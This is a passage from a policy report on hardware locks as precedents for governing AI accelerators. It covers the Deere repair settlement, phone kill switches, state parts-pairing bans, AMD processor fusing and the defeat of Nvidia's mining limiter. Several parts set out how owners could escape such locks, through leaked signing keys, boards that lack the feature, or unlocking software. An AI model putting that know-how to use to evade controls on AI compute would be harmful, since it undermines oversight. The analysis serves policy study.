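Deere had earlier signed memorandums of understanding with farm groups, but the tools it promised were often unavailable, worse than the dealers' or too expensive, and farmers had little means of enforcing the agreements. The 2026 order differs mainly in how it can be enforced. Deere must report every 60 days until it has provided everything on the schedule, and then annually. The FTC and the states can ask the court to hold Deere in contempt, and Deere has agreed that it can't avoid contempt by arguing that a provision was ambiguous. The court can also extend the order if Deere violates it.

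Nathan Proctor, who runs US PIRG's repair campaign, called the FTC's deal "much better" than the farmers' class settlement. Deere and the farmers' lawyers have since amended the class settlement to cover the same repair resources, but the FTC's deal still has stronger price rules and oversight. Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports that the FTC's deal raised questions about why the government did not take Deere to trial, which could have produced a ruling that applied to other makers. The National Farmers Union wants a permanent national law, according to Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026). Both settlements expire after ten years, and a large tractor can last much longer. Neither covers Deere's construction and forestry machines, which are the subject of a separate lawsuit.

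The FTC's order has legal force only once Judge Johnston signs it, and the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Deere & Company* page lists the case as pending. Deere has promised to comply in the meantime. But the order's ten-year term and the deadlines for Deere's compliance reports and for the letters telling owners about their new rights all run from the date of the signature.

Those letters may matter a good deal. In 2025, Deere launched PRO Service, the subscription tool through which it provides most of this access, starting at $195 a year per machine. A year later it had about a thousand daily users, according to a Wired article quoted by Tsai (2026) in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*. The class of farmers who paid dealers for repairs is at least 200 times as large. Daily use understates how many farmers use the tool, since nobody repairs a tractor every day, but Wired's reporter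 also found that Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it. Many farmers may also keep calling the dealer out of habit.

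## Laws that require locks and laws that forbid them

Deere opened its repair software after farmers and regulators sued, but legislatures have also regulated locks directly. In 2014 Minnesota and California required phone makers to provide an anti-theft lock. In 2024 Oregon passed the first US law to restrict parts pairing, according to Consumer Reports' *Oregon State Legislature passes landmark right to repair bill*.

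### The phone kill switch

A kill switch lets the owner of a stolen phone make it useless to whoever has it. Lawmakers took up kill switches because of street robbery. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) cites the San Francisco district attorney's finding that more than half of the city's robberies in 2012 involved a mobile device.

Minnesota acted first, in May 2014, but its law requires little. Under the text in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Smartphone Antitheft Protection* (2025), new smartphones made from 1 July 2015 must come with free "antitheft functionality" or be able to download it. The law does not define the term. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) cites The Verge's Sean Hollister, who objected that the law is toothless. An app that only showed the phone's location would probably comply.

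California's law, which covers phones made from the same date, is much more specific:

- The lock must be able to stop an unauthorized user from making calls, texting, browsing or using apps, although emergency calls must still work.
- It must survive a factory reset, and it must prevent anyone but an authorized user from reactivating the phone on a wireless network.
- An owner who gets the phone back must be able to restore it.
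- The phone must prompt the owner to turn the lock on during setup.
- The owner may turn it off at any time, and nobody else may do so unless the owner has chosen them.

The legislators wanted the lock on most phones because thieves can't tell which ones have it. Immobilizers similarly did little until most cars had them. But the legislators left the final choice to the owner, apparently expecting most people to accept a lock their phone offered.

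California's smartphone kill-switch law also guards against misuse by the state. A government agency that wants to use the lock to cut off somebody's service has to follow section 7908 of the state's Public Utilities Code, which generally requires a court order. Deere's customers had no comparable rule when they learned that somebody could disable a harvester remotely.

### Did phone theft fall?

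In February 2015 officials in New York, San Francisco and London, who had been campaigning for kill switches, announced that iPhone thefts were down 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and that thefts of all smartphones in London were down 40% in a year. The two state laws can't have caused these falls, because neither applied to phones made before July 2015. Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in September 2013, is a more plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weak.

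The sources disagree about the period the American figures cover. Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) gives them as changes over the 12 months after Apple introduced its lock. The Register's *Now not even muggers want your iPhone* (2015) gives the same percentages for January 2013 to December 2014, a period that starts eight months before the lock existed. According to PYMNTS, Apple did not turn the lock on by default until September 2014, so many iPhones may have been unprotected in the months after its introduction.

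Some thieves also seem to have switched phones. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports that, according to New York's attorney general, thefts of Samsung products had risen as thefts of Apple products fell, and criminals had learned to target devices without kill switches. In San Francisco, Samsung thefts rose 12%, though the technology writer Elmer-DeWitt (2014) pointed out that this hardly reduced the preference of the city's thieves for Apple products. Displacement was only partial, because thefts of all smartphones fell by 27% in San Francisco and 16% in New York.

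The national figures are even harder to interpret. Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) estimates from surveys that Americans had 3.1 million phones stolen in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, but the method changed slightly between the two surveys. The organization's estimate for 2012, which the California bill cites, was 1.6 million. By these estimates, thefts almost doubled in 2013, then fell by a third in 2014 but remained above the 2012 level. None of the figures separates locked phones from unlocked ones, whereas the Dutch study made that distinction for cars.

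The laws may have had more effect on other phone makers. Google and Microsoft promised kill switches in their next operating systems, and one of Elmer-DeWitt's readers noted that they did so only after Minnesota passed its law.

### Phone theft now

Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, said in 2015 that monthly phone thefts had halved since September 2013, which meant 20,000 fewer victims a year. That implies about 20,000 thefts a year remained. London recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

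By 2024 nearly every new smartphone could be locked, but thieves had found ways to make money anyway. Gangs export phones, and middlemen in London unlock them or break them up for parts. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, estimates that the trade is worth £50 million a year. That is about £700 a phone across the 71,867 offences recorded in 2025, so stolen phones are evidently still valuable.

The police also report that as phone security improves, more criminals target the owner. These criminals pose as a trusted organization or make threats to get the password that unlocks the phone. The owner's right to turn the lock off gives thieves a reason to do this. With governing hardware, employees of the manufacturer or a regulator would be able to release the lock, and criminals could target them in the same way.

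Theft in London has been falling again, with 39,793 offences between January and August 2026, 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Police credit a long campaign of arrests and raids on second-hand shops. Tahir (2026), in *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft*, reports that they broke up one gang responsible for 40% of the city's phone thefts.

The London police also credit Apple for the fall in phone thefts. Apple shares data with them on whether stolen phones reconnect to mobile networks, and earlier in 2026, after more than two years of talks with the police, it made stolen devices harder to profit from. The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026) reports that iPhone thefts fell 18% in a year. That is about the same as the fall for all phones, but iPhone thefts should have fallen faster than thefts of other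 phones if Apple's help had been the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because the periods differ and iPhones may make up most of the total. The police still want the government to consider a law that would hold phone makers to their promises.

### What Oregon forbids

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) defines parts pairing as a manufacturer's practice of "using software to identify component parts through a unique identifier". Manufacturers may still do this. But for equipment first made and first sold or used in Oregon after 1 January 2025, they may not use pairing to do any of three things:

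1. Prevent or hinder an owner or independent repairer from installing a working replacement part or enabling its function, even if the manufacturer has not approved the part.
2. Reduce the equipment's functionality or performance.
3. Display misleading warnings about unidentified parts that the owner can't immediately dismiss.

Error 53 would clearly have violated the ban. An accurate notice that a battery did not come from Apple would probably be legal. The ban covers the iPhone 17 but not the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September 2024, before the cut-off date.

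Apple opposed the bill's pairing rules. John Perry, who works on secure repair at the company, told legislators in February 2024 that Apple agreed with most of the bill, but that these rules would force manufacturers to accept parts of unknown origin, which would weaken security, safety and privacy. Google, which also makes phones, had endorsed the bill in January. The House passed it 42 to 13 with no exception for fingerprint or face sensors, the parts for which Apple's argument is strongest.

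Oregon's bill has other exceptions. Manufacturers need not supply tools that would override, without the owner's authorization, anti-theft or privacy measures "that the owner sets". They may use pairing to limit a battery that overheats. The bill also exempts cars, farm machinery, medical devices, game consoles and electric toothbrushes.

Enforcement will be slow. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, after a consumer complains, and only over violations from 1 July 2027, two and a half years after the cut-off date. The state has therefore not yet been able to penalize anyone. The maximum penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year for one continuing violation, which is little to a large phone maker. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to stop, which is a more serious threat.

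### Colorado, Washington and the European Union

Colorado and Washington adopted Oregon's three prohibitions almost word for word, for products first made after 1 January 2026. Washington's legislators passed their bill with one vote against it in each chamber. GeekWire lists Microsoft among the companies that have come to support such laws.

Colorado's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) and Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1483* (2025) answer the objection about sensors by allowing pairing for stand-alone biometric parts, provided the maker does not build them into a commonly replaced part such as the screen or battery. A maker that puts the fingerprint reader under the screen therefore can't use the reader to justify pairing the screen. Colorado also lets a device use pairing to record and display its repair history.

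On current iPhones, disabling Face ID after the camera unit is swapped looks permissible in Colorado and Washington but could be a violation in Oregon. The exception for biometric parts does not cover the iPhone 18 Pro's rear camera. Repair Assistant accepts a genuine replacement, so a working camera from another manufacturer would be the harder test.

Only the state attorney general can enforce Washington's law. In Colorado, violating the law is a deceptive trade practice, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right to Repair Digital Electronic Equipment*. Because both pairing bans cover only products first made after 1 January 2026, they affected few devices in their first year.

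The European Union's repair directive, 2024/1799, has applied since 31 July 2026. Manufacturers of listed goods must repair them on request and may not use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify doing so. This wording is vaguer than Oregon's list, and courts will have to decide which factors count.

The EU's ecodesign rules for phones and tablets, in force since June 2025, allow manufacturers to keep pairing parts, which the rules call "serialised" parts, but require them to give professional repairers the software to re-pair those parts. Manufacturers may insist that the owner authorize the replacement first.

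### Which laws reach a data centre

| Law | What it covers | When its limits on pairing apply | Accelerator sold only to businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Goods generally used by households | Products first made after 1 January 2025 | Not covered |
| Washington | Goods generally used by households | Products first made after 1 January 2026 | Not covered |
| Colorado | Almost any hardware that depends on digital electronics, apart from listed exemptions | Products first made after 1 January 2026 | Covered |
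| EU repair directive | Listed goods bought by consumers | Since 31 July 2026 | Not covered, although the list includes servers |
| EU phone and tablet rules | Phones and tablets | Devices put on the market since 20 June 2025 | Not covered |

Oregon and Washington also exclude anything that has never been on retail sale to consumers. Their household test depends on the product rather than the buyer, so a gaming graphics card would count as a household product even if a company used it to train AI models. According to Ubergizmo (2024), Minnesota's repair law covers data-centre equipment but has an ambiguous exclusion for "critical infrastructure". That law predates the first pairing ban.

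Colorado has no household test and no exemption for servers. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-090* (2026) would have exempted information technology equipment "intended for use in critical infrastructure", defined as systems so vital that losing them would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health.

The Denver Gazette's *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from ‘right-to-repair’ law fails* reports that Representative Anthony Hartsook, one of the sponsors, argued that hostile actors could use repair instructions to reverse-engineer vital systems. Jake Blough, a retired IT repairman, replied that manufacturers don't make different servers for different customers. A school could lose the right to repair a server because a power plant used the same model.

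iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* warned that other states would copy the wording. SecuRepairs, a group of security experts who favour repair laws, said it would hand Cisco, IBM and others a near monopoly on repairing their equipment.

Senator Marc Snyder, another sponsor, said that every other state with a similar law exempted critical infrastructure. Oregon and Washington do not explicitly exempt it, though their household test has much the same effect on servers. An amendment would have let the attorney general review claims to the exemption by considering whether the equipment was meant for critical infrastructure and whether the maker sold it under business or government contracts. AI servers in a large cloud data centre could plausibly have met both conditions.

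The Senate passed the bill 22 to 13 on 16 April, and a House committee killed it 7 to 4 on 27 April, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026). Colorado's pairing ban therefore still applies to AI accelerators.

### How Colorado would treat a governance binding

Suppose a company sells an accelerator in Colorado that works properly only with its paired controller. The controller fails, and the operator fits a working replacement. If the accelerator does not run, the maker has apparently used pairing to block a working part. If it runs slowly, the maker has used pairing to reduce performance. Colorado bans both for equipment first made after 1 January 2026.

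The maker could reply that a controller that measures nothing is not a working replacement. That is a reasonable defence against a sham controller, but it does not justify blocking a genuine spare, which the operator must be able to install. Colorado also requires manufacturers to give owners the repair tools they provide for their equipment, with software tools free of charge, so the operator could demand the re-pairing tool. The maker's best answer would be that Colorado requires companies to help reset security locks on tractors and powered wheelchairs but exempts makers of other digital equipment.

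Some designs would be less likely to violate the pairing ban. An accelerator that only recorded the change of controller and displayed it to an inspector would fit the exception for repair history. An operating licence of the kind CNAS proposes does not identify a component, so the ban probably would not apply to it. The ban might also not cover a controller added to accelerators first made before 2026, which would be another advantage of off-die hardware.

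Legislation could remove most of the problem. Colorado's act does not authorize owners to alter equipment so that it violates federal or state law, and a federal statute requiring the binding would override a conflicting state law anyway. A manufacturer that added the binding voluntarily, or under an informal agreement with the government, would have much less protection.

### Whose lock it is

Oregon, Colorado and Washington protect anti-theft and privacy measures that the owner sets. California's kill switch fits that description, since the owner benefits from it and can turn it off. Deere's software restrictions did not fit it, because they served Deere and its dealers.

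People may also accept a lock but object to who controls the key, as iPhone repairers did over fingerprint sensors. Apple's Repair Assistant and the EU's phone rules address that complaint without removing the lock.

Whether users can switch off a lock seems to matter less than whether it gets in their way. Drivers usually can't switch off an immobilizer, but they put up little resistance when governments required one, presumably because a driver with the right key never notices it. The operator of an AI data centre would notice a governing lock whenever the rules stopped a job the operator wanted to run.

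Lawmakers also accept locks that mainly protect people other than the owner when the danger is specific. Examples are Oregon's battery exception and the emissions shutdown on Deere's tractors, which the FTC settlement leaves in place but lets farmers reset during a repair.

Emissions controls are probably the closest legal precedent for governing hardware, because they burden the owner and benefit everyone else. The Clean Air Act requires engines to meet a standard and separately prohibits disabling the controls or selling devices that defeat them, so the controls don't depend on owners' goodwill or a manufacturer's contract terms. Binding AI chips to governing hardware would need a similar law to have the same legal status.

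## AMD processors fused to a server maker's boards

Dell and Lenovo lock many of their AMD processors using a feature AMD calls Platform Secure Boot. Once one of these processors has started in a Dell server with the lock turned on, it will not start on another company's board. No law requires the lock, and no legislature seems to have tried to ban it. It is closer to what an AI accelerator would need than the locks on car keys or phone screens, because the processor itself enforces it.

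### From power-on to refusal

The lock is meant to stop attackers from altering a server's boot firmware (often called the BIOS), the first code the main processor runs. This firmware sits in a memory chip on the motherboard. Malware hidden there runs before the operating system, so the operating system's defences can't block it.

AMD's EPYC server processors contain a second, much smaller processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which runs its own software. Khatri and Phelps (2019), in *Defense in-depth*, a technical note for Dell, explain that it starts first and holds the main cores back until it has checked the boot firmware. The security company IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024) gives the order of the checks:

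1. The security processor compares AMD's root key, a public key supplied with the firmware, with a fingerprint of that key stored in the chip.
2. It uses AMD's root key to verify the computer maker's signing key.
3. It uses the maker's key to verify the first part of the boot firmware.
4. If every check succeeds, it releases the main cores, which run that firmware and check the next part.

If the firmware fails, the security processor halts the machine.

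Alone, these checks would let a processor start with firmware from any maker whose key AMD had signed. One-time fuses narrow the choice to a single maker. In 2020, AMD told ServeTheHome, a server review website, that its processors leave the factory unlocked and can start on any maker's board. The first board with the locking feature turned on sets the fuses, and after that the processor works only on boards that use the same signing key. For a new Dell server, this typically happens in Dell's factory, but it also happens when a customer puts a new off-the-shelf processor into a Dell server.

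The fuses lock an AMD processor to the server maker's signing key, though people often describe the lock as tying it to one board. Dell's *Securing the Digital Frontier* (2024) gives both descriptions, first saying that the fuses bind each processor to "a specific motherboard" and then that the lock is to the vendor's signing key "rather than the motherboard". The second matches AMD's account and makes more commercial sense. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB* points out that a server's board may cost $600 and its two processors $10,000. If the lock were to the board, a board failure would make the processors useless. Because it is to the key, a technician can fit another board from the same maker without re-pairing anything.

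The processor checks the signature on a firmware file rather than sending a challenge to a live device. Anyone can copy a signed file, though this matters little here because Dell writes its firmware for Dell's boards. But an accelerator that checked only the signature on its controller's firmware would have no evidence that the controller was genuine.

### Why the processor stopped being portable

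An AMD processor fused to Dell's boards fails on both a Supermicro board and a Dell board with malware in its firmware, because in each case the firmware lacks Dell's signature. The security processor cannot tell the two cases apart, so a rule that blocks the malware also blocks the other maker's board.

Server makers could have protected their firmware without this side effect. HPE, another large server maker, first told ServeTheHome that it used AMD's feature, then corrected itself in September 2020. It said it does not set fuses in the processors and instead puts the root of trust, the component all later checks depend on, in the silicon of its own BMC. An owner can therefore reuse a processor from an HPE server elsewhere.

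Intel processors could also still be moved between server makers' boards. ServeTheHome attributed this to weaker security, but one of its readers explained that Intel has a comparable feature, which stores the fingerprint of the maker's key in a separate chip on the motherboard. Another reader suggested that AMD put the check in the processor because it designs its processors to work without such a chip. This is plausible, but AMD has not confirmed it.

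HPE's approach suits an owner who wants clean firmware, but it would not work for governing hardware, because the BMC protects its own board and the processor runs just as well without it. Dell and Lenovo's version limits what an owner can do with the processor itself.

Many of ServeTheHome's readers thought the makers' real aim was to damage the used market. One argued that a processor could erase its encryption keys when moved to a new machine, which would protect the old owner's data and leave the chip usable. That would not meet AMD's stated purpose, though, because the processor would still run altered firmware. The readers' suspicion has some basis, because the lock makes it harder for customers to avoid the makers' upgrade prices by buying a cheap configuration and replacing the processor, and Dell and Lenovo may have wanted those sales as well as the security.

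### Buyers who could not tell

ServeTheHome discovered the lock by accident in 2018, when an EPYC processor it had tried in a Dell server would no longer work in its other test machines. It could move processors between its Supermicro and Tyan systems without this problem. After mentioning the lock in a review two years later, the site learned from messages it received that many people in the trade had never heard of it.

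The resale trade in server processors depended on moving them between machines. Buyers would order a server with the cheapest processor, fit a better one bought elsewhere and sell the original. Recyclers took retired servers apart because the processors were worth more separately. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* explains that you can't easily tell by looking at a processor whether a board has set its fuses. On the wrong board, a locked processor behaves much like a dead one. A reseller who doesn't know which machine a processor came from may have to refund the buyer without finding out whether the part is faulty.

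Dell told ServeTheHome that reusing a processor in another maker's server was "a rather limited use case" for customers disposing of old equipment, and that it had chosen to "err on the side of security".

Lenovo confirmed in April 2021 that it used the lock in its EPYC servers, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*. The report followed a complaint from a user who had bought several Lenovo workstations and found their processors locked. By that December, Lenovo was also using the lock in small desktops with AMD's Ryzen Pro processors. When a user installed a new processor, these desktops displayed a warning and let the user turn the lock off for that processor, but the original processor was already locked. A reader receiving about 250 Lenovo desktops tried the supplied processor in retail boards from several makers, and none of the boards would start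 with it.

ServeTheHome urged its readers to disclose the lock when selling a processor, and its *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* noted that some sellers had started to do so, mainly for EPYC. Resellers now mention the lock in product titles, such as The Server Store's *AMD EPYC 7351P 2.4GHz 16 Core 64MB 170W SP3 CPU (Lenovo Locked)* and PC Server and Parts' *DELL LOCKED AMD EPYC 7513 2.60 GHz 32C SP3 100-000000334 DDR4-3200 128MB*. The refurbisher Renewtech's listing, *LENOVO 02YE603*, is marked "Vendor Locked". Locked chips still have buyers because anyone with a server from the right maker can use them.

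Many makers did not enable the lock. Klotz noted in 2021, in *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering*, that buyers could still get AMD processors without it. When IOActive tested AMD laptops, almost none had the lock enabled. Acer replied that it was optional, and Lenovo said it had made the lock standard on its consumer laptops in 2022. Lenovo did not want to enable it on older machines already in use, because unexpected problems would be "likely to frustrate consumers". Binding accelerators already in service would carry the same risk, and a mistake recorded in a one-time fuse is permanent.

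The lock also seems to be a setting on Lenovo's servers, since Lenovo lists separate messages for servers with the fuse policy on and off. One of them, *FQXSFPU4073G*, is a warning that the policy is on but the processor is unfused, and Lenovo advises putting the original processor back. Because this is only a warning, the server probably still runs. The board may therefore accept an unlocked processor, even though a locked processor won't work in the wrong board. An owner who wanted to escape a similar lock on accelerators could use new ones on a board without the feature, unless the accelerator's maker set the fuses before selling them.

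The confusion continued into 2026. In *Precision 7865 CPU Upgrade (Threadripper Pro)* (2026), a February thread on Dell's support forum, a Dell workstation owner had bought a faster processor that would not start and could not tell whether it was faulty or locked to another maker. A reply suggested that Dell's firmware might support only the processors Dell originally sold with that model.

### Can anyone undo it?

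There is no publicly known way to reset the fuses in a locked processor. Neither AMD nor the server makers offer a process for re-pairing a processor with another maker's boards. When a customer asked for an unlocking guide in *How yo unlock processor* (2022), a Dell moderator replied that Dell had none.

A market for unlocking these processors does not seem to have appeared either, although there is some demand. In *Unlock EPYC Dell processor on Supermicro Motherboard*, an undated post on a forum for people who modify boot firmware, a user offered $250 to anyone who could get a Dell-locked EPYC to work. The only person who replied asked for screenshots. This is weak evidence, because a private service might not advertise on a hobbyists' forum, but sellers of Deere's software and of iPhone screens that pass Apple's check were much easier to find.

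One reason there is no market for unlocking EPYC processors may be that unlocking is worth little. Nobody would pay more for it than the difference in price between a locked processor and an unlocked one of the same model, and a buyer can avoid the problem by choosing an unlocked one or a server from the right maker. A small price difference on a modest number of used chips may never repay the cost of developing an attack. Freeing an AI accelerator from limits on its use could be worth far more, so the lack of an EPYC unlocking market is weak evidence about whether such a lock would survive a wealthy opponent.

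The lock depends on AMD's security processor as well as the fuses. Researchers have published physical attacks on that processor, which require skill and direct access to the hardware. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that could let someone with administrator rights run code on the security processor, and supplied a fix for server makers to distribute in BIOS updates. The flaw does not obviously help the owner of a locked processor, because an administrator can act only on a machine that has already started.

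A leaked signing key would be more serious. Anyone holding Dell's key could sign firmware that every Dell-locked processor would accept, a class break. IOActive found that the fuses can also record which versions of a maker's key are no longer valid, so a maker could revoke a leaked key. But each processor would have to receive the revocation in an update, and an owner who wanted to use the leaked key would avoid it.

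IOActive also found that, on one Lenovo laptop with the feature enabled, Lenovo's firmware didn't check some of the boot code that runs after the part AMD's processor checks, so an attacker could change it. Lenovo issued updates. AMD's check had worked as designed, but the protection as a whole also depended on Lenovo's code.

ServeTheHome proposed a lawful way to reuse locked processors. A one-way step would permanently remove a processor's lock and bar it from ever using Platform Secure Boot again. The processor could then run in any machine with the feature turned off, but a seller could not pass it off as secure. Governing hardware could not allow such a step, for the same reason it could not allow Schoen's owner override.

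### Grumbling without a law

ServeTheHome's readers complained that the lock caused vendor lock-in and electronic waste. Several promised to stop buying AMD or Lenovo, and one looked forward to a right-to-repair law that would make the lock illegal. Some also feared that malware could set the fuses and permanently disable processors.

But people who buy new servers were often content with the lock. Two readers who buy servers for their organizations said they wanted the feature, and one was shifting some spending to AMD partly because of it. The first owner usually keeps the processor in its original machine for several years and never notices the lock. The lock mainly hurts the next owner, who may be a recycler, a small business or a hobbyist. The first owner also gets a lower resale price, but that loss is small compared with the cost of running a server.

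The number of people affected is also small. One reader counted three sales on eBay in North America over 90 days of a Ryzen Pro model from a few years earlier, compared with more than 100 of the ordinary version. More than 200,000 farmers qualified for a share of the Deere settlement, and millions of voters have dealt with cracked phone screens. A farmer whose tractor stops at planting time can lose part of a crop, while the buyer of a locked processor can usually return it and buy another. The used-server trade also had no counterpart to the farm groups that pressed Deere for years, and it could not easily use the state pairing bans, which either exclude servers or cover only the newest ones.

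The quiet reception of Dell's lock is a poor guide to how buyers would receive a governing lock. Dell's lock protected its customers, and most of the inconvenience fell on later buyers. A governing lock would restrict the first buyers, including some of the largest companies in the world.

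## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, has already sold chips that restrict what buyers can do with them. In February 2021 it halved the speed at which a new graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had a strong financial reason to get around the limit, and by May 2022 they could mine at full speed on most of the affected cards.

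At that time, the Ethereum network paid miners to run a guess-and-check calculation repeatedly on their computers. Each guess was one hash, so a miner's income was roughly proportional to their hash rate, usually given in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). Graphics cards do this work well. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, reported that miners could earn about $15 a day from Nvidia's best card and were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, while gamers found store shelves empty.

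### The "secure handshake"

Nvidia announced the limit in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), a week before the GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. The card's driver, the software that controls it, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Nvidia also introduced separate mining cards, which were no use to gamers because they had no display outputs.

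Smith and Cutress doubted that the limit would last, because a single hacked driver would be a class break, removing the limit from every RTX 3060. They also explained that Nvidia could not limit the cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using their old drivers.

Nvidia replied that the limit did not depend on the driver alone. Its spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo wrote on Twitter that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing it (Knight 2021, *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter*). PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes the company as saying that "end users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver".

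### How long it held

Nvidia accidentally removed the limit itself less than three weeks after the launch. A test driver for developers contained internal code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that it had no expiry date and people already had copies.

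According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter has been cracked*, users of that driver reached 46 to 47 MH/s, against a full speed of about 50. But the driver worked only on Windows and only for a single card in an ordinary PC, so it did little for professional miners, who mostly used Linux and ran many cards per machine.

Nvidia could not fix the RTX 3060s it had already sold, so it changed the new ones. Cards shipped from mid-May 2021 would not work with drivers older than a corrected version. Smith guessed in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) that Nvidia did this with one-time fuses. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021) reported a test in which one of the revised cards mined at about 21 MH/s, with no loss of speed in games.

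Later that month Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. The new cards' boxes and shop listings carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, to distinguish them from earlier versions, which mined at full speed. Buyers of used AMD processors had no such label to identify the locked ones.

The revised limit held for three months. In August, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a mining program had raised limited cards from 50% of full speed to between 68% and 70%. In October, another program, T-Rex, used the remaining capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time. In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, still said that nobody would be able to unlock the cards completely, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021).

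In early 2022, the criminal group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia. The security company Sophos reports that the group first demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter. It then offered to sell a bypass for $1 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* (2022). Nvidia confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and proprietary information. The group seems never to have released a bypass, and police apparently arrested some of its members before it could.

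In May 2022, NiceHash, a mining software company, released the full unlock in a program that anyone could download. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that it raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 77 MH/s to about 109. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* also reports the full unlock of that model and predicts that it will renew miners' interest in the cards. On 19 May, NiceHash recovered 90% of the speed of two recent models that had a newer version of the limiter, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

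| Date | What changed | How long the limit had held | Ethereum speed, as a share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia released the wrong driver | Under 3 weeks | Over 90%, for single cards on Windows |
| August 2021 | NBMiner update | 3 months on the revised cards | 68–70% |
| October 2021 | T-Rex update | 5 months | About 70%, plus a second currency |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's unlock | 12 months | 100% on most models |
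| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash's unlock for the last two models | About 4 months on those models | 90% |
| October 2022 | Nvidia dropped the limit | | 100% on all models |

The limit lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining, a change known as the Merge. About a month later, users noticed that the latest Windows and Linux drivers no longer slowed mining on the cards, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed this with a closely related currency, which an RTX 3080 Ti mined at 103 MH/s, up from 75. Mining was still far from profitable at the higher speed.

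The limit did reduce miners' output before public software fully bypassed it. A limited card bought in mid-May 2021 and always run with the best public software would have mined at half speed for about three months, at 70% for nine, and at full speed for the last four before the Merge. Over those 16 months it would have produced about 74% of what an unlimited card produced, not counting any second currency.

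### What a miner gained

A miner's electricity bill hardly depends on the limit, so almost all the income from extra speed is profit. If a card at full speed brings in *R* dollars a day, raising it from a share *s*<sub>0</sub> of full speed to a share *s*<sub>1</sub> is worth

gain per month = 30 × *R* × (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>)

According to Smith, an RTX 3060 without the limit earned a profit of about $5 a day in March 2021. The revised card drew 119 watts while mining, which costs $0.29 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so *R* was about $5.29. Going from half speed to full speed was therefore worth about 30 × $5.29 × 0.5 = $79 a month. The card's list price was $329, so the extra income would have paid for it in a little over four months. Each percentage point of speed was worth about $1.60 a month per card, or $1,600 a month for a thousand cards.

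Prices had fallen by the time NiceHash finished removing the limit. Tom's Hardware put the profit on an RTX 3080 Ti at about $3.50 a day in May 2022. Its test card gained 32 MH/s, or 29% of its full speed of 109 MH/s, which was worth at least $30 a month.

This helps explain why Lapsus$ faced a difficult sale. At $30 a month per card, a miner who paid $1 million in early March would have needed about 5,000 of these cards to earn it back before the Merge. Tom's Hardware doubted that even a large operation would pay, partly because free software already recovered much of the speed.

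An unlocking program is a better investment if every miner can use it. Jon Peddie Research, a market analysis firm, estimated that miners bought about 700,000 graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021. If unlocking had added $30 a month to the earnings of only 70,000 limited cards, their owners would have earned an extra $2.1 million a month. Unlocking one more card cost almost nothing. Demand was high enough that somebody also released a fake unlocker, which turned out to be malware.

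### Recognizing a workload

The limiter had to ensure that the card ran only with approved drivers and firmware, and to recognize Ethereum mining.

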